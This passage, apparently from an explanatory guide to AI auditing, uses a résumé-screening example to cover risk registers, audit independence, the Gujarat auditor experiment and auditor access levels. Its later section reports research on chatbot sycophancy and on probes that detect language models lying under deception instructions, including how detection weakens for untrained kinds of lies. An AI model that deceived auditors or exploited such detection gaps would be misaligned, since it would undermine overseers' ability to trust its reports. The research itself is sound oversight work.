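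The failure analysis then goes through the system part by part. Suppose the résumé software has a file reader, a scoring model and a screen that shows the recruiter the top 100. The file reader sometimes loses the dates from résumés laid out in two columns. The model treats missing dates as a career break and lowers the score. The recruiter never sees the rejected résumés, so nobody notices. Both parts could pass their own tests, the file reader by extracting 98 per cent of all text correctly and the model by scoring complete résumés well, while the whole system rejected people because of their page layout.

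Davis and colleagues reviewed how auditors deal with this kind of failure. They screened 4,259 documents gathered by November 2024 and found 58 in which the connections between parts were central to an audit. The connections can link the components of one system, a system and the place where people use it, or several AI systems. The third kind matters if the résumé vendor builds its product on another company's language model, because a change to that model could alter the scores without any change by the vendor.

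The 58 documents show a field at an early stage. Almost two thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. Only about a tenth checked compatibility (whether the links between a system's parts work properly together), and still fewer checked whether anyone had clear authority over the decisions. Some measured the wrong thing, such as a study that set out to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but reported only how accurate the models were. Davis and colleagues attribute part of the problem to access, since the parts often belong to different companies and only a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors. Their search relied mainly on academic databases and excluded ISO and IEEE standards, so industry practice may be somewhat better.

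### A risk-register entry for the résumé software

Auditors and product teams keep the risks they find in a risk register, with a rating for each risk and the name of somebody responsible for it. In a common form of FMEA, the team gives each risk three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and detectability. A high detectability score means that the problem is hard to notice. Multiplying the three gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. An entry for the career-break problem might look like this, with invented scores:

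| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The software marks down career breaks, so women lose interviews |
| Evidence | Impact ratio of 0.67 on last year's 1,000 applications |
| Severity | 7: applicants lose a chance of a job and never learn why |
| Likelihood | 8: the gap appears in most hiring rounds |
| Detectability | 6: applicants can't see the problem, and the vendor checks once a year |
| Initial rating | 7 × 8 × 6 = 336 |
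| Safeguard | Remove career breaks from the model's inputs and calculate the impact ratio every month |
| New scores | Severity 7, likelihood 4, detectability 2 |
| Residual risk | 7 × 4 × 2 = 56; impact ratio of 0.85 on the same applications |
| Owner | Head of the screening product |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or as soon as the vendor retrains the model |

When the vendor reruns last year's applications with the safeguard in place, 54 men and 46 women get interviews, compared with 60 and 40 before. Some risk remains because other details, such as total years of experience, can still reveal career breaks. The severity score stays at 7 because a woman who misses an interview loses as much as before. If the change makes the scores less accurate, the vendor should record that trade-off too.

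The owner should be one person with the power to change or withdraw the software. If an entry lists the owner as "the AI team", there is no particular person to ask when the review date passes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that audit results about a model go out of date faster than those about logging and access controls, and much faster than those about who makes decisions. They were writing about the most capable models, but the same reasoning supports an early review whenever the résumé vendor retrains its model.

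### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The scores are ordinal, which means they rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so the fall from 336 to 56 doesn't show that risk fell sixfold. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy safety report, explains that there is therefore no formal justification for multiplying such scores or averaging them across raters.

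The method can also give very different risks the same rating. Suppose the résumé software might leak applicants' health information, which the team scores at 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detectability. Suppose it also often shows interview times in the wrong time zone, which scores 2, 9 and 3. Both risks are rated 54. A manager who ranks risks by rating would give them equal priority, just below the residual career-break risk of 56.

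The tie depends on how the team numbered its ten severity levels, which was an arbitrary choice. Doubling the number at each level (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) would keep the levels in the same order and change nothing about either risk. But the leak would then score 256 × 2 × 3 = 1,536, while the time-zone fault would stay at 54.

Better detection can also lower a risk's rating without reducing the harm. If the vendor introduced the monthly check but did not change the model, the career-break rating would fall by two thirds, from 336 to 7 × 8 × 2 = 112. Just as many women would still miss out on interviews unless somebody acted on the results of the check.

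Other formulas also require judgement. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) compares several ways of combining likelihood and severity. A simple average weights the two equally, while a quadratic formula gives more weight to severity. Choosing between them means deciding how much a rare disaster matters compared with a frequent nuisance. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), it may not be possible to measure psychological, financial and physical harms on one scale, so people using its framework only rank harms by severity.

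Likelihood ratings are easier to base on data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) ties each likelihood level to a range of odds, with each level ten times as likely as the one below. In the résumé example, the 500 women who applied got ten fewer interviews than they would have at equal selection rates, so about 1 in 50 lost an interview. That falls in level 7, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. After the safeguard, the shortfall is four interviews, or 1 in 125, which falls in level 6. Another auditor could check these figures against the records, which isn't possible with an "8" alone.

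A team can still use multiplied scores to roughly sort a long list, but it should keep the three separate scores visible and examine every risk above a certain severity, whatever its total score.

### Which document to consult for what

Somebody deciding whether a model suits a particular use would start with its model card, a short document in which developers describe what they built the model for, how they tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. A buyer of the résumé model, for example, might learn from the card that the vendor tested it only on applications for office jobs, and so decide not to use it to hire nurses. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset, and includes how its makers collected the data.

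The EU AI Act will require much more from providers of high-risk systems once its rules for these systems apply in December 2027. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the system's intended purpose, the main design choices, the training data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. An authority should be able to tell from the documentation how the provider built the system and why the provider believes it complies. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

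An authority would check the risk-management records that Article 9 requires to see which risks the provider identified. The provider must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update its analysis throughout the system's life. It must also judge the residual risk to be acceptable. The act doesn't prescribe a scoring method or set a threshold for acceptable residual risk, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

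Logs are used to work out what happened in a particular case. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a job applicant who first suspects discrimination a year later. Logging is harder for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing scores or text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data through each inference and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

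Providers write all of those records, but the organisation that uses a system may know more about the people it affects. Under Article 27, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with the résumé software would therefore need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

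Frontier developers publish risk reports to explain why they consider a model acceptable to release. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report to their board, or an equivalent body, on whether their risk procedures are adequate, as Gomez and colleagues describe.

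Readers of such a report also need to know how far to trust the tests behind it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of how an evaluation was done. In it, evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They also justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and list changes that would make the results obsolete, such as further training of the model.

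Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how much they disclosed, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen reports gave no information on selection and payment. A low score doesn't mean that an evaluation was bad, but it does mean that an outsider would struggle to judge its quality.

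### Complete records with important gaps

An auditor can produce every required document and still not find out whether a system is safe to use. A study of DNA software that Jin and colleagues published in April 2026 found that audits could comply with the ASB 018 standard and still fail to set limits on the software's use.

Before running the software, a laboratory analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. Two of the five laboratory reports described tests that used the true number, which an analyst on a real case doesn't know. In a third, from New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard lists testing accuracy and evaluating what users enter as separate requirements, so a laboratory can meet both without measuring how users' mistakes affect accuracy.

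The laboratories also often failed to decide in advance what would count as a good result. Maryland's state police found false-negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but they had not stated what they expected. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum work required and what must be done first, such as declaring which kinds of sample the laboratory intends to analyse.

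They deliberately read the standard as leniently as its wording allowed. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's included a claim of compliance. The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard permits, but much weaker evidence that laboratories took advantage of that leniency. The older reports still suggest that a laboratory could meet the new standard without changing what it already did.

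Canada's public register of government AI has similar gaps, although it is not an audit. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which the federal government released in November 2025. About 86 per cent are for government staff. Departments described at length what the tools can do and how much time they save, but rarely explained how staff learn to use them, when staff may overrule them or how often the tools go wrong. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify the system's data sources.

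One entry concerns a border agency tool that searches for matches across 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers as possible risks. A traveller can learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether an officer must act on a flag. Few entries mention a completed algorithmic impact assessment, which federal rules require for automated decision systems. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so departments may well have training and safeguards that they didn't describe there, but travellers can't use undisclosed safeguards to challenge a decision.

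### What records are good for later

The main reply to these criticisms is that even imperfect records help people assign blame and correct mistakes afterwards. Raji and colleagues recommend the design history file because it lets people reconstruct the key decisions after a failure. Their map of who worked on what also shows whom to ask. For the résumé vendor, stored model versions would show when the gap between men and women appeared.

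The DNA cases support this reply, up to a point. Courts have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's documented limits. Jin and colleagues note that in *U.S. v. Lewis*, a federal court admitted some of the evidence and excluded the rest on similar grounds. The judges could do this because the laboratories had committed to limits that others could check. One of the five reports in the study instead advised analysts to "exhibit caution" after finding false negatives, and a defence lawyer could do very little with that. The résumé vendor's register entry is more useful because it contains a measured impact ratio, a named owner and a review date, so anyone with access to the records can check whether the vendor did what it promised.

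## How do internal and external auditors differ?

Auditors differ in how much of the résumé vendor's risk register they can see. The vendor's internal auditor can open it at any time. An external auditor hired by the vendor sees what the contract covers, and an official sees what the law allows. A journalist sees it only if someone leaks it, but doesn't need anyone's permission to publish.

### Four kinds of auditor

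| | Internal auditor | Hired external auditor | Publicly appointed auditor | Uninvited outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially all records, staff and unreleased versions | What the contract or an audit law provides | What the law provides, sometimes against the auditee's wishes | The public product and any published or leaked records |
| Independence | Separate from the product team, but has the same employer | A separate organisation, but the auditee usually chooses and pays it | Doesn't depend on the auditee for work, but may face political pressure | No contract with the auditee, but has its own funders and aims |
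| Timing | Any stage, including before release | Before or after release | Before or after release | Almost always after release |
| Expertise | Knows the system and the people who built it | Knows audit methods and can compare clients | Knows the law, and may need to hire technical experts | Often knows the subject or the people affected |
| Publicity | Usually none | Depends on the contract or law | Depends on the law | Normally publishes everything |
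| Power to force change | Through the board | Through an adverse opinion, if a regulator or customer acts on it | Can sometimes block a product or start enforcement | Through publicity, or as evidence in court |

Writers on AI audits often classify them as first-, second- or third-party, but they disagree about what the terms mean. *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats an auditor with a contract from the auditee as a second party and reserves "third party" for those without one, such as regulators, researchers and journalists. Brundage and colleagues also count hired auditors as third parties. A vendor that advertises a "third-party audit" could mean either, so a customer should find out who paid for it.

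Some auditors fit two categories. In the EU, for example, member states designate notified bodies, but the provider of an AI system chooses which one to use. A public appointment also does not guarantee independence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* expresses doubt that a state inspector is truly independent when the state runs the system under inspection.

Uninvited outsiders choose their own questions, and the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, describes audits such as ProPublica's as pivotal in building support for action on harms from AI. But outsiders typically get little access to data or models. Researchers who studied an algorithm at AMS, Austria's public employment service, had to work from documents about it. An outsider couldn't calculate the résumé software's impact ratio without the employer's records.

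### The three lines model

The three lines model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, is a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk within an organisation. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to companies that provide AI systems. The first line is the department that develops and runs the system. The second is a risk-management department that checks the developers' work. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two.

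At the résumé vendor, the product team would calculate the impact ratio every month and correct the model when necessary. A risk manager would set the minimum ratio of 0.8 and review the monthly figures. The internal auditor would check whether the team did the calculation and what the risk manager did when the ratio fell to 0.67. If the risk manager approved ratios below 0.8 for three months in a row, the auditor would report that as a failure of the second line.

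Who an auditor reports to matters as much as how the work is divided. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) explains that the first two lines belong to management, while internal audit answers to the governing body, usually the board of directors. A head of product who dislikes a finding therefore can't simply tell the auditor to drop it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that this separation from senior management makes internal auditors more objective and gives the board information that managers might not volunteer.

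The same paper warns that companies often implement the model poorly. A vendor with 15 employees may have one person doing the work of two lines. Even in a large company, the board that receives the auditor's report also wants the product to sell.

### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor can act before a product harms anyone, as Raji and colleagues intended with their pre-launch audit. Most external auditors can only start once the product is in use, and by then a résumé-screening program might have rejected thousands of people.

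Internal auditors can also see things that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. They can read engineers' bug reports, try unreleased versions and learn which tests the team skipped to meet a deadline. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle because the auditor already works for the company.

*Outsider Oversight*, by contrast, criticises lawmakers in the EU and the US for concentrating on audits that companies commission, carry out, pay for and control themselves. It quotes the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee's suggestion that such audits might be "better than regulations". Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders could bring a wider range of expertise and perspectives, and fewer conflicts of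 interest.

These criticisms mostly concern whether outsiders should believe an internal audit. An internal auditor may well be the best person to find the career-break problem and get it fixed, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether that happened. A company that wants its audits to be both effective and credible can let an external auditor examine the internal auditor's work.

### AstraZeneca's ethics audit

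In late 2021, AstraZeneca, a drug company with about 76,000 employees, used both internal and external auditors to examine how it governed AI. Its internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, report that they observed the company for 12 months before and during the audit. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each.

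The auditors judged AstraZeneca against ethics principles it had published in November 2020. They questioned staff and read documents to review the company's overall governance and then a selection of AI projects. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom said of the questions about documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

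Most of the problems were familiar for a large organisation. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager said that the department's "large scale analytics" used only long-established statistics. AstraZeneca avoided the argument by listing examples of systems that the principles did and didn't cover. This was practical but left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose which projects they examined. An auditee could easily hide a bad project under this arrangement, though Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone did.

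Research staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of it in terms of money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the systems they sold to the company. If an audit covers only systems that a company builds itself, managers may be tempted to outsource the risky ones.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, although Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light. They weigh this effort against an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. They also saw benefits before the auditors reported anything. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and departments to develop procedures for following them.

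The study did not measure whether the audit made any AI system safer or fairer. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research, through a studentship administered by his university. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) extends the observations to two years, but three of its authors worked for AstraZeneca and had helped shape the governance it describes. Both papers are more useful on the practical difficulties, which the company had little reason to invent, than on whether the audit succeeded.

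### Interviews with 34 people in the field

AstraZeneca's auditors reported to decision-makers inside the company, which seems to be common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews about private-sector audits with 34 people who worked in or around AI ethics auditing in seven countries. The audits followed the stages of a financial audit but tended to lack strong stakeholder involvement, external reporting and ways of measuring success. If an audit of the résumé software had these weaknesses, it would not consult rejected applicants or tell them the result, and the vendor might never find out whether the audit had helped.

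Auditors also concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached a result), at the expense of other ethical principles. Schiff and colleagues link this to regulators' emphasis on managing technical risks. Auditors struggled with vague regulations, too few staff, and data systems that weren't designed for audits. Since the study relies on interviews, it can't show how often particular audits left out the people affected.

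*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the auditing field, recommends legal requirements to address some of these gaps. Companies would have to undergo independent audits against clear standards, disclose the main findings for other experts to review, and tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. Auditors would involve the communities most likely to be harmed.

### When the auditee chooses and pays

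An external auditor whom the auditee chooses and pays has a financial reason to please it. If the résumé vendor's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.67, the vendor may hire somebody else next year, and other vendors may hear about it. The auditor could avoid this without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation or testing a more favourable sample.

Illinois and the EU ban fees that depend on an audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this pressure remains because the auditor may still expect a favourable finding to lead to future work or access. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can also change its auditor, as X has done.

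Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

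Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in its air emissions and waste water. Under the state's existing safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

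These rules had not worked well. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped measurements.

All 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat took part in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

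- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, chosen at random.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

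The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked a sample of those factories without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which would have made the factories look compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

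Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as within the limits was 29 percentage points higher for auditors under the old system than for the engineers. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the scheme.

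About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the comparison group, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

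The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. Still, the Digital Services Act and the Illinois act let the auditee choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The finding most likely to carry over is that the same audit firms became more honest when somebody else paid them and checked their work. AI auditors would probably respond to those incentives too.

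The remedy would be harder to apply to audits of a frontier developer's safeguards. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again a week or two later. Anyone with the same application records can likewise recalculate an impact ratio. But whether safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of judgement. If two auditors disagreed, that alone would not show that one of them had cheated, and an accuracy bonus would be difficult to calculate.

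Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study that later submitted audits, so honest reports gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio to enforce, so it puts much less pressure on employers.

Cost and staffing also seem to make the Gujarat system easier to adapt for hiring software than for frontier models. An audit in the experiment cost about $900, and 42 firms did this work in the first year. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that even their lowest level of frontier AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They think only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialist non-profits and government institutes.

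### Proposed safeguards and their drawbacks

Random assignment prevents an auditee from choosing a lenient auditor. It works best when there are many auditors with similar skills, but AI auditors are few and their skills differ. Somebody who understands hiring software may know nothing about biological weapons. A regulator could draw only from firms with the right expertise, but for some subjects that might leave only two firms. Duflo and colleagues point out that random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for a proper audit.

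Pooled payment removes the auditee's control over the money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a regulator could run the pool or that an industry levy could fund it. They also see promise in having insurers pay for audits, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer mainly cares about claims, and an applicant who never learns why the résumé software rejected her won't make one. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend a particular model, and in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Illinois nevertheless lets developers hire their own auditors, which the embedded evaluator scheme proposed in California's AB 1 would not do.

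Cooling-off periods stop people from auditing a company they have just left, or from joining one they have just audited. In a small field, a long wait would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor. They acknowledge that the lead could become one in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. Many experts also own stock in AI companies, so a ban on owning shares would exclude them too. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs.

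Accreditation would help customers and regulators identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels, with extra qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity, and limited roles for people without accreditation. Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, though. A certificate shows that an auditor can do the work, but it has little effect on honesty unless somebody checks the auditor's reports and is prepared to withdraw the certificate. Expensive requirements could also keep out small firms and community groups. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for grading auditors' independence. Its author acknowledges that readers should be wary of frameworks from people with an interest in the audit market, and wrote the grading rules so that others could apply them without the author.

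A public body could check the auditors. In the United States, Congress established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with powers to set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The main objection is that the AI or auditing industry could gain control of the body, so Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries a large share of its board seats.

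The American precedent is only partly reassuring. Brundage and colleagues write that financial audits turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, even though the oversight board was several years old by then. Congress had let companies keep paying their own auditors and had rejected mandatory auditor rotation, which three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported. However, Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone might not have helped much.

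Researchers who study a company's AI systems uninvited need protection from that company. It can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking terms of service that it wrote to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues support a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith research, on conditions such as responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive data. Companies could promise this protection without a law, as many already do for people who report security flaws. An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, so anyone claiming protection would have to show that they had met the conditions.

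Hired auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and an auditor who fears this may turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit is most useful. But broad immunity would also protect careless auditors. If the developer could then use the audit to escape liability, people harmed by the system might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbour written to prevent that.

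## How much access does an auditor need?

An honest, well-paid auditor can still miss the career-break problem if the résumé vendor provides only scores. The auditor can use the scores to work out that women get fewer interviews than men, but may need to inspect the model, study its data or talk to its developers to find out why.

### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can give a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and uses a system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

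Most current AI models consist of many numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. When someone enters a résumé, for example, the model combines it with the weights in a series of layers. The intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer produces the output, often with a probability for each possible answer.

| What the auditor can see | What this can show about the résumé software | What it leaves open |
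|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether men and women get different scores, and whether changing a name changes a score | Why, and what happens with résumés nobody tried |
| Output probabilities | How close each rejected applicant came, so small differences show up in fewer tests | Why the differences arise |
| Internal activations | Whether the model picks up an applicant's sex from indirect clues | Whether that information affects the score |
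| Weights | How the model responds to the strongest known attacks and to further training | How employers use the scores |
| Training data | Whether the past hiring decisions in the data favoured men | Whether the model learned to do the same |
| Documents | What the vendor says it tested and decided | Whether the documents are complete and true |
| Logs | What happened to particular applicants | Anything the vendor didn't record |
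| Staff | Why the vendor made its choices, and which tests it skipped | Whether the staff remember correctly and speak freely |

An auditor with access to a company's documents may know as much as one with access to the model's weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo, which tests frontier models, also warns that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss problems that arise during development or internal use.

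According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and researchers and users have black-box access.

Auditors also need enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is long enough to run existing tests but rarely to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues would accept black-box access and little documentation for a minor update, and reserve white-box access and full information for cases such as a sharp jump in capability.

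### The 2024 argument about black-box access

Casper and colleagues started much of the current debate. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor who sees only outputs can find faults but can't rule them out. A model might behave well in thousands of tests and still fail when a particular phrase appears.

Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only look for a pattern in the answers. An auditor with access to the chatbot's activations can train a second program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the chatbot probably doesn't represent the user's politics at all, which is stronger evidence that it isn't tailoring its answers than any number of even-handed answers would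 be.

White-box access also lets auditors calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure. They can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability comes back, since the developer's safety training may have suppressed it without removing it. With the training data, they can trace a fault to its source.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from wider access, but the technical points don't depend on their affiliation. A greater weakness is that the paper mostly lists what each kind of access makes possible, without measuring how much it improves audits. Its authors also acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

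Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors should have at least black-box access. Such access gives auditors direct evidence about a specific system, works for any kind of model and exposes less of the company's proprietary information. Cen and Alur left open when an auditor needs more.

### Measuring what access adds

Cen later returned to that question with two colleagues in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the probe received, how many queries it could draw on and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and compared the results to see whether an auditor who lacks one resource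 can make up for it with another.

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and trained them on artificial data. With medium-sized and large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the main difficulty, as in an opinion poll, is that a small sample gives a rough estimate.

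**Altered answers.** An auditee can supply misleading evidence, so the second task was to tell whether a reported answer was the model's real answer to the auditor's query. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

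With outputs alone, the probes scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score (the number behind its yes-or-no answer) added 0.08, averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the first added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The average was therefore still only about 0.7 with full access, though probes with around 100 queries per model did better than those with fewer.

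This result limits the first one. A bias auditor may need only a system's outputs if they are genuine, but here the outputs alone weren't enough to confirm that. Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice. That is a fair assumption when the auditor tests the live product, but a risky one when the company relays the system's answers.

The third task concerned lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues used four existing models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. The models had judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

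The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results also varied by model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a Mistral model. Extra transcripts could make up for missing layers on the Mistral model, but generally not on the others. A regulator who based an access rule on one model could therefore get it wrong for another.

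The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge of a subject after a user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts usually lowered these scores slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the traces of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies for some other reason. The 0.67 figure is more relevant to auditors, who are usually looking for lies that a model was not instructed to tell.

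Even an AUROC of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because AUROC is not the share of correct verdicts. A detector that flags 90 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of honest replies scores 0.90. If 10 replies in 1,000 are lies, it will catch 9 and wrongly flag 99 honest replies.

The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each and artificial data, so their exact figures are weak evidence about commercial systems. The language models were more realistic, but the researchers tested them on only one task, with ready-made transcripts. The probes also needed training examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have, and a better method might learn more from the same access. The experiments didn't cover weights, training data, documents or staff. Still, they give good reason to doubt that one level of access can suit every audit, and Goyal and colleagues recommend that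 rules specify access, queries and computing power together for each purpose.

### Why companies object

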